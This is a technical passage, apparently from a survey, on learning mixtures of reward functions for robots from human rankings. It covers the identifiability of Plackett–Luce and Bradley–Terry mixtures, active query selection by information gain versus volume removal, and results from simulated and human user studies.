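In LunarLander, the mixture typically gave people's actual rankings a probability of about 1 in 370. The baseline typically gave them about 1 in 3,800, which is worse than guessing. On Fetch, the figures were about 1 in 110 for the mixture and 1 in 180 for the baseline, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Fetch study had only 13 pairs of people, and some of them may have had similar preferences.

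These results are weak evidence for a second mode because the mixture could have beaten the baseline for other reasons. The baseline adds up the features of the top trajectory in each ranking and scales the total to length 1, so it ignores the order of the other five trajectories and can't learn how consistently people answer. Fitting the same Plackett–Luce model with $M = 1$ would have isolated the effect of the second mode.

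*PrefMoE* provides a better controlled comparison on human data, but for a different kind of model. With labels from 100 annotators, the average score on simulated walking and running tasks rose by 4.2 points when the researchers went from one expert network to two, and by another 2.7 with four. On a door-opening task with labels from ten annotators, four expert networks did worse than one, succeeding 74.7% of the time compared with 80.8%. The researchers think the annotators agreed on what mattered in that task.

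PrefMoE also doesn't keep the reward functions separate. It blends the experts' rewards, with weights $g_k(\xi)$ that depend on the trajectory:

$$R(\xi) = \sum_{k} g_k(\xi)\, R_k(\xi).$$

PrefMoE gives each trajectory a single reward, even if half the users love it and half hate it, whereas a mixture gives it two. PrefMoE's gains may therefore come from having a more flexible single reward.

### Choosing the number of modes

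$M$ must be set before the model receives any rankings. Myers and colleagues tested larger values on artificial data with three features and 1,110 trajectories. In the first test, they simulated 250 sets of five reward functions and gave the learner the correct value, $M = 5$. Their method recovered the weights and predicted rankings much better than versions that chose queries in other ways. This is encouraging, because the bound they use guarantees recovery of only two modes from queries of six trajectories. But the test compares ways of choosing queries, so it doesn't show how much the extra modes helped.

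A second test, again with five true modes, varied the number of modes $M$ that the learner used between 1, 3, 5 and 7. Over 100 runs, the predictions were best with 5 and 7, and only $M = 1$ was significantly worse. At least on this task, using too many modes did little harm, and three did nearly as well as five.

Myers and colleagues suggest that fitting the model with several values of $M$ could reveal the true number of modes, but their own test gives some reason to doubt this. If models with 3, 5 and 7 modes predict about equally well, accuracy alone can't show that there are five. Good predictions also don't show that the learner found the right reward functions. The researchers couldn't measure that directly when $M$ was wrong, because the learned and true modes no longer matched one to one.

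Extra modes may turn out to be copies. When Babeş-Vroman and colleagues ran EM with five clusters for their two puddle experts, it produced two distinct policies and three duplicates. Duplicates are easy to spot on a small grid, but with thirteen noisy weights per mode it is harder to tell a copy from a group with slightly different preferences. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) avoids fixing the number of modes in advance by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows new modes to appear as needed to fit the data. The method samples from the posterior with a version of Metropolis–Hastings, and it learns from demonstrations rather than rankings.

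### From fixed features to neural networks

The mixture can only capture disagreements about things its features measure. None of the thirteen banana features records how close the arm passes to a person. If half the users care about this, the algorithm will treat their disagreement with the other users as noise or attribute it to something that happens to vary with distance, such as the shelf. The rewards are also linear in the features, so someone has to add any curve or interaction by hand, as Myers and colleagues did for medium speeds.

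Removing these limits while keeping the full posterior is difficult. Bıyık's thesis extends several of its methods to nonlinear rewards by approximating the posterior as a normal distribution, but only for rewards that are stationary and unimodal. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* measures uncertainty in neural reward models, but leaves data from several annotators to future work.

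Most of the newer work therefore uses EM or something close to it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a mixture of reward models for language models this way. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) criticises that approach for treating groups as if their preferences had nothing in common, and instead learns a representation that the groups share. Sharing also matters for robots, because users who disagree about shelves all dislike falling fruit, but the model of Myers and colleagues has to learn that separately for each mode.

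*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* applies both ideas to robots in a method called PREC. Users label short clips as good or bad. One network learns to describe the robot's movements from everyone's clips, without using the labels. Each group of users has its own small reward network, which takes those descriptions as input. EM assigns users to groups and trains the reward networks.

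PREC assigns each person to a group, while Myers and colleagues assign each ranking separately. Assigning people helps when each person answers several questions. In the example with runs A, B and C, one "A over C" answer gives mode 1 a probability of 0.917, and two from the same person raise it to 0.988 if that person has only one mode. The model of Myers and colleagues can't combine answers this way because it doesn't include who gave them. But it does allow for a driver whose preferences change when in a hurry, whereas PREC would have to put all of that driver's answers in one group.

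A neural network trained on a group of only two or three users may memorise their mistakes. PREC therefore trains each group's network on data from its members at full weight and from all other users at a small weight, called the "leak". Removing the leak lowered users' average satisfaction by 1 to 7% on all four simulated robots.

PREC sorted 30 users into groups, using 50 labels from each user. The researchers scored the groups by how well they separated users with different true preferences, on a scale where 1 is best. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27. Someone still had to choose the number of groups, and all 30 users were simulated. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) raises a related concern that an earlier method, which used one model per rater, worked on synthetic data but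 had not been shown to work on larger problems.

### Ambiguity within each mode

Splitting the data leaves less evidence for each reward function. With 15 rankings and shares of 60% and 40%, one mode gets about nine rankings and the other about six, and it is uncertain which rankings belong to which mode. On the banana task, the smaller mode's six rankings have to determine thirteen weights. Where they contain too little information, the prior pulls the weights towards zero, so a small group may appear to care less about everything than a large one.

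Each mode also has the ambiguities of a single reward function, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture may make this problem worse. For example, rankings leave a constant in the shelf weights undetermined, and that constant can differ between modes.

A second mode may capture random answers rather than a second set of preferences. If every weight in a mode is zero, all 720 orders of six clips are equally likely, so the mode fits someone who clicks at random. If a household has one careful ranker and one who sometimes clicks without watching, the best two-mode fit may have one mode for the household's real preferences and another for the careless answers. A robot that treats both modes as preferences could then try to satisfy preferences that nobody in the household has.

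## When the separate reward functions can be recovered

Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal some disagreements. Suppose half the rankings come from a mode that gives trajectories A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half from a mode that gives them −2, 0 and 2. Rankings from the first mode place A above C 98% of the time, and those from the second do so 2% of the time, so A wins half of these comparisons. The other two pairs also split evenly. People with no preference among the trajectories would produce the same even splits, so collecting more comparisons would not distinguish the two cases.

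Rankings of all three trajectories make it possible to distinguish a split between two modes from indifference. The order ABC has probability 0.763 under the first mode and 0.002 under the second, which averages to 0.38. CBA is equally common, and the other four orders have a probability of about 0.06 each. Indifferent rankers would produce each order with probability 0.17.

Unequal shares don't make pairs any more useful when the rewards are exact opposites. Take the earlier example in which 60% of rankers give speed a weight of +2 and 40% give it −2. If someone with weight +2 picks the faster of two runs with probability $p$, the faster run wins a share of

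$$0.6p + 0.4(1 - p) = 0.4 + 0.2p = 0.2p + 0.8 \times 0.5$$

of the comparisons. The last expression describes a population in which 20% like speed and 80% don't care about it. The two populations agree on every pair of runs, whatever their speeds, so a robot trained on pairs couldn't know whether anyone dislikes speed. If rankers instead pick the best of three runs spaced one unit of speed apart, the middle run wins 12% of the time in the first population and 29% in the second.

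### Identifiable, and generically identifiable

A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different probabilities for the data. For a mixture of reward functions, the parameters are the reward functions and each one's share of the mixture. Relabeling the reward functions or adding a constant to one of them doesn't count as a difference.

Generic identifiability is weaker because it allows exceptions that have measure zero, as a line has no area on a sheet of paper. Rewards and shares drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception. Two modes with exactly opposite rewards are an exception, since every reward in one must equal the other's with its sign reversed.

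Both definitions assume that the learner knows the exact probability of every answer. As Zhang and colleagues point out, they therefore don't account for how much data is needed or how hard the computation is. Recovering an identifiable mixture may still require more answers than anyone will collect.

### How many modes a ranking can separate

Rankings can also fail to identify the separate reward functions. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that a mixture of $M$ modes is not identifiable when there are at most $2M - 1$ alternatives to rank. With two modes, three alternatives are therefore too few, even if everyone ranks all three.

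The proof constructs pairs of mixtures that are impossible to tell apart. The table gives an example with three trajectories, A, B and C, in which B and C have the same reward in every mode and only the reward of A varies.

| | One mode | Other mode | A ranked first | A ranked second | A ranked third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First mixture | 70% of rankings, picks A first 40% of the time | 30% of rankings, picks A first 80% of the time | 52% | 29% | 19% |
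| Second mixture | 20% of rankings, picks A first 20% of the time | 80% of rankings, picks A first 60% of the time | 52% | 29% | 19% |

Since B and C are interchangeable, these percentages determine the probabilities of all six orders. An indifferent ranker would put A first a third of the time, so both modes in the first mixture give A a higher reward than B and C. In the second mixture, a fifth of the rankings come from a mode that gives A a lower reward than the other two. Even unlimited rankings of these three trajectories would not show which mixture is correct.

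A fourth alternative removes the problem for two modes. Zhao and colleagues proved that every mixture of two Plackett–Luce modes over four or more alternatives is identifiable, with no exceptions. For larger mixtures they proved generic identifiability when there are at least six alternatives and

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

where $K$ is the number of alternatives in the ranking, $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down and the exclamation mark is a factorial.

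| Trajectories ranked ($K$) | Generically identifiable up to | Some mixtures can't be recovered from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2 modes | 4 modes |
| 8 | 6 modes | 5 modes |
| 10 | 24 modes | 6 modes |

The last two columns overlap for $K = 8$ and $K = 10$. For instance, with eight trajectories and five modes, unrecoverable mixtures exist but have measure zero. With six trajectories and three modes, neither result applies, but Zhao and colleagues conjecture that such mixtures are identifiable.

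Zhao and colleagues also warn about an earlier political science study, which fitted four modes to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the modes as voting blocs. Four modes over five candidates are not identifiable, and the generic result doesn't cover five candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. Zhao and colleagues say the interpretation needs to be checked, though they don't claim that such a set exists.

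### Why the bound contains a factorial

The proof of the generic result treats one ranking as several separate answers from the same mode. Take a ranking of six trajectories and look only at the order within three pairs: A and B, C and D, E and F. A Plackett–Luce ranker behaves as if they added independent noise to each trajectory's reward and then sorted the totals. The pairs have no trajectory in common, so under any one mode their orders are independent. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the orders of the three pairs, then

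$$P(x, y, z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, a_m(x)\, b_m(y)\, c_m(z),$$

where $a_m$, $b_m$ and $c_m$ give the probability of each order under mode $m$. The left side is a three-dimensional table, or tensor, that the learner can estimate by counting. Each mode contributes a simple table built by multiplication, and recovering the modes means splitting the total back into these simple tables.

With only two groups of trajectories, the table would be a matrix, and a matrix usually splits into such products in many ways. A third group can make the split unique. Zhao and colleagues use a theorem by Allman and colleagues (2009), which guarantees this for almost all parameters if

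$$\min(M, n_1) + \min(M, n_2) + \min(M, n_3) \ge 2M + 2,$$

where $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the numbers of possible orders in the three groups. They put two trajectories in the last group, so $n_3 = 2$, and divide the rest equally between the other two. The condition then holds when $M$ is no larger than the number of orders in one of the big groups. A group of $(K-2)/2$ trajectories has $((K-2)/2)!$ orders, which is where the factorial comes from.

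The bound is sufficient but probably far from necessary. It would allow only one mode for $K = 4$, although two modes can be recovered from rankings of four alternatives. The proof also ignores much of the ranking, because it uses only the order within each group. A model with five modes over six trajectories has 29 unknowns, while the distribution over full rankings of six has 719 independent probabilities.

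### From six trajectories to a whole dataset

Zhao and colleagues assume that everyone ranks the same full set of alternatives. A robot can't work this way, because nobody will rank 351 banana runs at once, and if the dataset contained only six runs, the robot couldn't choose which ones to ask about. Myers and colleagues therefore prove a corollary for queries of size $K$ drawn from a larger set, with the same bound on $M$.

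The extension works because the learner can link overlapping sets of six trajectories. Unlimited rankings of one set determine each mode's rewards on those six. If one trajectory is replaced with a new one, the old and new sets share five. Unless two modes have the same rewards on all five, the learner can use those rewards to match the modes across the sets, and so place the new trajectory on the same scale. Repeating this step covers the whole dataset.

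The theorem of Zhao and colleagues lets each alternative have any reward, whereas Myers and colleagues use linear rewards, computed from a short list of weights. With thirteen weights, six suitably varied banana runs can have any combination of rewards, so "almost all rewards" also means almost all weights. With only three features, the possible rewards of six trajectories have measure zero among all combinations. The theorem allows exceptions of measure zero, so it doesn't guarantee recovery for any of these rewards.

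The five-mode test by Myers and colleagues used three features and exceeded the guarantee's bound of two modes. It still succeeded, which shows that recovery can work well beyond the guarantee, at least for randomly drawn mixtures with only 19 unknowns (three weights for each mode and four free shares). The result doesn't prove that no other mixtures fitted the data, and it doesn't extend the guarantee to thirteen features or to real people, who follow Plackett–Luce only approximately.

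### Whether pairs are really insufficient

Myers and colleagues argue from the theorems of Zhao and colleagues that existing comparison-based methods can't be extended to several modes, because one can construct cases where pairwise comparisons fail. Such cases exist, but for rankings of two alternatives, the theorem covers only a dataset in which everyone compares the same two. A robot can ask about many different pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model links the answers, because the reward of an alternative A affects its results against both B and C.

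A year later, Zhang and colleagues proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry modes over at least five items is generically identifiable from pairwise comparisons alone. This holds even if the learner never knows whether two answers came from the same mode.

Counting equations and unknowns suggests why five items are needed. With one item's reward fixed at zero in each mode, two modes over $n$ items have $2(n-1)$ unknown rewards, plus one unknown share. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs has one win rate, so four items give 6 win rates for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 for 9. This doesn't prove that five items are enough, because the equations are nonlinear and could have several solutions. Zhang and colleagues write the equations as polynomials and prove that, under certain conditions, the number of solutions at one suitable example holds for almost all parameters. They then check an example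 with computer algebra software.

So the opposite-rewards case is an exception, and "pairs cannot identify several modes" is too strong as a general claim. It is still reasonable advice, because mixtures close to an exception are almost as hard to recover. In a slightly changed version of the speed example, 60% of rankers have a weight of +2 and 40% have −1.8. With enough different speeds, pairs now determine the mixture in principle. But a population where 20% have a weight of 2.53 and the rest are indifferent to speed gives nearly the same answers. For runs one, two or three units apart, the two populations' win rates never differ by more than about 0.1 percentage points. On average, it would take over a million pairwise comparisons to favour the true population by 20 to 1, but only about 40 choices of the best of three runs spaced one unit apart.

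The result also depends on having two distinct groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, allow any distribution of linear rewards across users. They prove that one pairwise comparison per user isn't enough to identify this distribution, even with infinitely many users. Their proof uses reward functions that are exact opposites.

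Opposites become common when preferences vary continuously. Suppose the weight on speed follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of people then dislike speed, and each of them has an exact opposite among those who like it, so the two people's answers cancel in every comparison. The data would look the same if nobody disliked speed and 32% of people didn't care about it.

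Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each user to choose the best of three options. They work on language models, but the method applies equally to robots. Under mild conditions, and with enough variety in the options, one such choice per user identifies the whole distribution, a result they take from earlier work in econometrics. This is consistent with the example where rankings of three trajectories failed, because there everyone ranked the same three. Zhang and colleagues likewise need at least four items when people choose from sets of three.

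All of these positive results rely on the choice model being correct. Bradley–Terry specifies an exact curve for how the error rate falls as the reward gap grows, and the learner detects a mixture when win rates depart from that curve. If real people's errors follow a different curve, the learner may infer two reward functions from the answers of a single careless ranker.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows what can be learned without such a model. It analyses each query separately, assuming nothing about how one answer relates to another. If a comparison splits 50:50, everyone may be answering at random, half the people may firmly prefer each option, or everyone may find the options equal and pick one only because the interface requires it. No test based on anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases, yet a robot should respond differently to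 each. It could average out random errors, but a firm split may call for different behaviour for different users.

### What knowing who answered adds

Even choices among three trajectories may not show which preferences the same people hold. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) gives an example with four alternatives and rankers who make no mistakes. In the first population, half the people rank them ABCD and half BADC. In the second, half rank them BACD and half ABDC. Both populations give the same results for every pair and every set of three alternatives.

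Suppose A and B are clean runs to the top and bottom shelves, while C and D both knock fruit off the middle shelf, C quickly and D slowly. In the first population, people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. A question about three runs can't include both pairs, so the robot learns that people are divided on shelves and on speed, but not which preferences go together. It might choose the wrong speed for everyone who wants the top shelf.

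Knowing that several answers come from the same mode helps recover the separate reward functions. A full ranking of four items provides this information automatically. Two pairwise comparisons from the same person, A against B and C against D, also provide it.

Oh and Shah use this information to recover mixtures from pairwise comparisons. Code each answer as +1 or −1, and let $P_{im}$ be the average answer to comparison $i$ under mode $m$. Single answers reveal only the overall average. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are one person's answers to two different comparisons, their product has the expected value

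$$\mathbb{E}[x_i x_j] = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m P_{im} P_{jm}.$$

Products of three answers give a similar sum with three factors in each term. The algorithm splits these sums into modes, much as in the proof by Zhao and colleagues, and then computes each mode's rewards from its win rates. Pairwise comparisons that looked useless when anonymous become informative when answers from the same person are linked. In the opposite-rewards example, a person prefers both A to B and B to C 40% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who answers at random.

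The guarantee holds only if the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items. Otherwise, their relative rewards can't be determined. The modes' lists of average answers must also be linearly independent, meaning that no list is a linear combination of the others. Two modes with exactly opposite preferences violate this condition because one list is the other multiplied by −1. The guarantee doesn't cover them, even though the products show that people disagree.

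For $M$ modes over $n$ items, the guarantee gives an upper bound on the number of people needed that grows roughly as $M^{3.5} n^3 (\log n)^4$ when the items' rewards are unrelated. With 351 banana runs, $n^3$ alone is 43 million. With features, the robot learns 13 weights per mode instead of 350 separate rewards, so an answer about one run also helps it learn about others.

Oh and Shah also analyze the case where each person answers more questions. In their example with two equally common modes, the bound on the number of people needed falls in proportion to the number of answers each person gives, up to a limit. Researchers can therefore recruit fewer people, though the total number of answers stays about the same.

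According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), even minimal information about annotators can also improve learning substantially for language models, and full feedback from every type of user lets a learner converge on the best single policy for all of them.

Asking people the same question twice helps to tell disagreement from carelessness, and it also measures how much they disagree. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts themselves, equals half the variance between people's average answers. In the opposite-rewards example, two people asked to choose between A and C disagree 50% of the time, but the same person changes their answer only 3.5% of the time. This measure doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, and a robot could use it on a small share of its queries and leave the rest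 anonymous.

Repeating a question doesn't separate random errors from indifference, because someone forced to choose between equal options will also contradict themselves. An "about equal" button measures indifference directly. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule based on 512 anonymous answers per query did little better than chance at telling random errors, lasting disagreement and indifference apart. Adding both repeated questions and an "about equal" button made the rule reliable. They generated the data from their own model, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show how people would behave.

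The timing of the second question matters. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their lasting preferences are accounted for. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it for consistency, which makes a random choice look like a firm preference. Waiting a week reduces this problem, but preferences can also change with mood. A driver might be timid on a quiet Sunday and aggressive when late for work. If asked once in each mood, this driver will seem inconsistent, and the robot may treat two clear preferences as noise.

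## Choosing which trajectories to ask about

A household will probably answer only a few dozen ranking queries, so it matters which trajectories the robot shows. The 351 banana runs can form about 2.5 trillion different sets of six, and the robot would learn little from many of them. It can't learn which shelf a user prefers from six runs to the same shelf. If earlier rankings have shown that everyone dislikes falling fruit, another query about spills will mostly confirm it.

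With active querying, the algorithm uses the answers so far to choose the next query. Myers and colleagues choose the query with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the mixture's rewards and shares.

### Information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90:10 chance has 0.47 bits and a certain outcome has none. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters and $x$ for the answer to query $Q$, the information gain is

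$$I(Q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[H(\theta \mid x, Q)\right].$$

This is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the answer. Computing it directly would take a new posterior for each of the 720 possible rankings, but Bayes' rule gives a shorter route. The gain is also the average logarithm of $P(\theta \mid x, Q) / P(\theta)$, and that ratio equals $P(x \mid Q, \theta) / P(x \mid Q)$. Therefore

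$$I(Q) = H(x \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(x \mid Q, \theta)\right].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the reward, because people don't always answer consistently. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, conclude that a good query is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the user can give confidently.

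Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability to the user preferring the top shelf and 50% to the bottom one. If it shows two nearly identical runs to the top shelf, the user would pick each half the time, whichever shelf they prefer. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit and would still have 1 bit if the preference were known, so the question yields 0 bits of information about the preference.

The robot could instead show one run to each shelf. If users pick the run to their preferred shelf 90% of the time, the answer still has an entropy of 1 bit, but only 0.47 bits would remain if the robot knew the preference, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The original definition gives the same result. After the answer, one hypothesis has a probability of 90%, so the uncertainty about the preference has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47.

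### Why volume removal can choose a useless query

An earlier method counts only the first kind of uncertainty. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, introduced volume removal for a simulated car. An answer multiplies the robot's belief in each candidate reward by the probability that this reward gave to the answer. The beliefs then add up to less than 1, and the volume removed is the amount by which the total has fallen. On average, a query removes

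$$1 - \sum_x P(x \mid Q)^2.$$

This is largest when the robot assigns every answer the same probability, whatever the reason. The table compares the two scores for four pairs of runs, using the same two hypotheses as before.

| Query | Picks the first run if they prefer the top shelf | Picks the first run if they prefer the bottom shelf | Information gain | Volume removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
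| Two nearly identical runs | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Top shelf or bottom shelf | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.50 |
| Top shelf or middle shelf | 90% | 50% | 0.15 bits | 0.42 |
| Clean run or spill | 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 0.18 |

Volume removal scores the nearly identical runs as highly as the best query in the table, and higher than a query that would teach the robot something. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query made of $K$ copies of one trajectory always gets the highest possible score, $1 - 1/K$. They explain that volume removal worked in practice because the search usually stopped at a local optimum before finding this useless query.

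Even when the trajectories differ, they may be too similar for the user to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be best. To split the range in half, it might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A choice between 2 and 8 splits the range at the same point. If the reward falls with the square of the distance from the preferred speed, the reward gap is 30 times larger for the second question, so the user is much less likely to make a mistake.

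### Searching trillions of queries

For a mixture of reward functions, Myers and colleagues estimate the information gain by simulation:

1. Draw 100 candidate mixtures $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{100}$ from the posterior, using the short chains described earlier.
2. For a candidate query, simulate one ranking $x_i$ from each mixture.
3. Score the query by how much more probable each ranking is under the mixture that produced it than under the average mixture.
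4. Change the query and score it again.

With $N = 100$ mixtures, the estimated gain is

$$\hat I(Q) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{P(x_i \mid Q, \theta_i)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(x_i \mid Q, \theta_j)}.$$

The score is zero if all the mixtures predict the same rankings, because every fraction is then 1, and high if each mixture predicts rankings that are unlikely under the others. The fraction can't exceed 100, so the estimate can't exceed 6.6 bits, although a ranking of six trajectories could in principle provide 9.5.

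The algorithm searches for a better query using simulated annealing. At each step, it replaces one of the six trajectories with another. It keeps the new query if the score improves, and sometimes keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck, but becomes less likely to do so as the search goes on. Myers and colleagues run ten searches of 30 steps each and use the best query found. This covers about 300 of the 2.5 trillion possible banana queries, so it should find a good query but almost certainly not the best.

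When a robot models users' preferences as a mixture, a query that divides users may still be uninformative. Suppose the robot already knows that half the rankings come from people who want the top shelf and half from people who want the bottom one. It can't predict which shelf the next ranker will choose, but it won't learn anything new about the mixture from the answer.

The score also reflects the limits of pairwise comparisons. In the earlier example of two opposite reward functions over runs A, B and C, comparing two runs at a time couldn't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If the robot considers these two explanations equally likely, comparing any two of the runs has an information gain of 0 bits, while ranking all three has a gain of 0.14 bits.

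### Choosing one query at a time

Finding the best sequence of queries is NP-hard even with a single reward function and pairwise comparisons, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Myers and colleagues choose queries greedily, looking for the best next query without considering later ones.

For some objectives, choosing queries greedily is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the value of the best sequence. The guarantee requires that a query never becomes more valuable as answers come in. Bıyık and colleagues claimed a similar guarantee for information gain. Myers and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, point out that it does not hold when the robot chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. In some artificial cases, greedy choice can fall below any fixed fraction of the best result.

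With the two shelf hypotheses, an unexpected answer can make the next query more valuable. If the robot is 90% sure that the user prefers the top shelf, asking about the top and bottom shelves has an information gain of only 0.21 bits. But if the user picks the bottom shelf, the hypotheses become equally likely again, and another query of the same kind has a gain of 0.53 bits.

This also affects when the robot should stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a cost, such as the user's time, and stop when no query is worth its cost. They prove that this rule is optimal, but again assume that queries don't become more valuable. If each query has a cost equivalent to 0.25 bits, the robot in the last example stops immediately under this rule. If it instead asked once, and then once more only after a surprising answer, it would gain 0.307 bits on average at an average cost of 0.295. The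 rule loses only 0.012 bits here, so it still seems a reasonable default.

A robot that learns from both demonstrations and queries should collect the demonstrations first, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*.

Another objection is that information gain counts uncertainty about the reward even when resolving it wouldn't change what the robot does. If the robot can always avoid a spill, its behavior doesn't depend on whether a spill lowers the reward by 3 points or 7, but it may still use queries to find out. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites evidence that methods that mainly try to reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters can be suboptimal for this kind of learning.

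### How much data active querying saves

Myers and colleagues compared information gain with random queries and volume removal on 75 simulated pairs of reward functions. They measured how well each method predicted new rankings, and how many queries it took for information gain to match the other methods' final scores.

In LunarLander, information gain needed about 35% less data than random queries and 60% less than volume removal, which did worse than choosing at random. On the banana task, it needed about 25% less than either. Information gain also significantly reduced the error in the learned weights in LunarLander, but not on the banana task. The researchers suggest that the banana dataset may be too small for the choice of queries to matter much, or that its runs make learning easy because most have the highest or lowest possible value on some feature.

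They also trained a LunarLander policy on each learned reward function and scored it with the true one. Policies earned significantly more reward when the queries used to learn the reward function were chosen by information gain rather than at random. The scores varied widely, mainly because some of the true reward functions allow much higher totals than others.

Two online studies then tested the method on people. The LunarLander study, with its two hidden instructions, had 24 participants, and the banana study had 26, in 13 pairs. For each banana query, the researchers randomly chose one member of the pair to answer, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each participant or pair answered 15 queries chosen by information gain and 15 random ones in a mixed order, then ten more random queries to test the predictions.

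Choosing queries by information gain led to significantly faster learning than choosing them at random in both studies. In LunarLander, the learned reward predicted people's rankings as well after nine or ten active queries as after 15 random ones, or about 35% fewer. In the banana task, active querying needed only about 10% fewer, or one or two queries. Both methods reached similar accuracy by the end, so active querying helped mostly early on. The test may slightly understate its benefit, because the test queries were random and so resembled the random training queries more closely.

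The banana result concerns only predictions of how people would rank the 351 recorded clips, which they watched online. The researchers trained no policy on the Fetch, so the result doesn't show how well the robot would behave.

### Are informative queries harder to answer?

An informative query could be unpleasant to answer. As the robot learns, the remaining questions are increasingly about difficult trade-offs, and users may tire of making one close decision after another. Information gain partly accounts for this, because it gives a lower score to queries that the choice model predicts people will answer inconsistently. But under Plackett–Luce, that prediction depends only on the reward gap, not on how many ways the clips differ.

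Bıyık and colleagues tested how hard the queries were to answer with 15 people on two simulated robots and 12 people on a Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 pairwise comparisons chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, without knowing which method had chosen them. Participants found the information-gain queries significantly easier in all three tasks. They also preferred the behaviour learned from those queries in the two simulated tasks, the only ones where the researchers tested this.

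This shows that people find information-gain queries easier to answer than volume-removal queries, which sometimes paired trajectories that people couldn't tell apart. Whether informative queries are also easier than random ones is less clear, since information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries in simulations. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* compared the two with people, but measured only predictions, not how easy the queries were to answer.

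Newer methods suggest that informative queries can be made easy to answer. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a method that combines active queries with the design of the robot's environment, participants gave its queries a median ease score of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 and 5 for two alternatives. Merker and colleagues found that telling people which feature the robot was unsure about made queries significantly easier to answer. Some participants liked knowing what to look for, but others felt restricted, and one preferred to balance the features without help. People also rated queries as much less physically demanding than guiding the robot by hand (3.8 versus 31.7 on average), and the researchers found no evidence that queries took more mental effort.

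Asking for more detailed answers also gets more information from each query, but *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) warns that it increases users' mental effort. The paper instead changes the model of how people respond, so the question stays as simple as before.

The number of queries may matter more than the difficulty of each one. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study on assistive robots for people with paralysis, tested a procedure that needed up to 153 pairwise video comparisons. Participants completed only about 41 before the 30-minute limit, and the researchers reported severe fatigue. Queries are therefore worth choosing carefully, since even a 35% reduction would spare a tired user many comparisons.

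### Showing users better behaviour

Another drawback of information gain is that the robot may not appear to users to improve. The robot is most uncertain about a ranking when its current reward function gives all the trajectories the same score, so once that function is nearly correct, the user sees trajectories that are about equally good, and often mediocre. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving through Interaction* that this hides the robot's progress from the person teaching it.

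Their alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), a general method for finding good solutions from rankings alone. CMA-ES keeps a normal distribution over trajectory features. It draws a few trajectories, has the user rank them, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the highest-ranked ones. It also changes the distribution's shape to explore promising directions further. The trajectories improve over time, but many are close to the centre, so users may struggle to tell them apart.

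*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* introduced CMA-ES-IG in 2024. The algorithm draws many more samples than it needs and groups them into as many clusters as there are trajectories in the query. It shows the user the trajectory at the centre of each cluster, so the options are both promising and different. It relies on the distance between clusters to make the ranking informative, and never calculates information gain despite the "IG" in its name.

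Dennler and colleagues simulated 100 users who each ranked four trajectories in each of 30 rounds. The table gives the average alignment between the learned and true weights over those rounds, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
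| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

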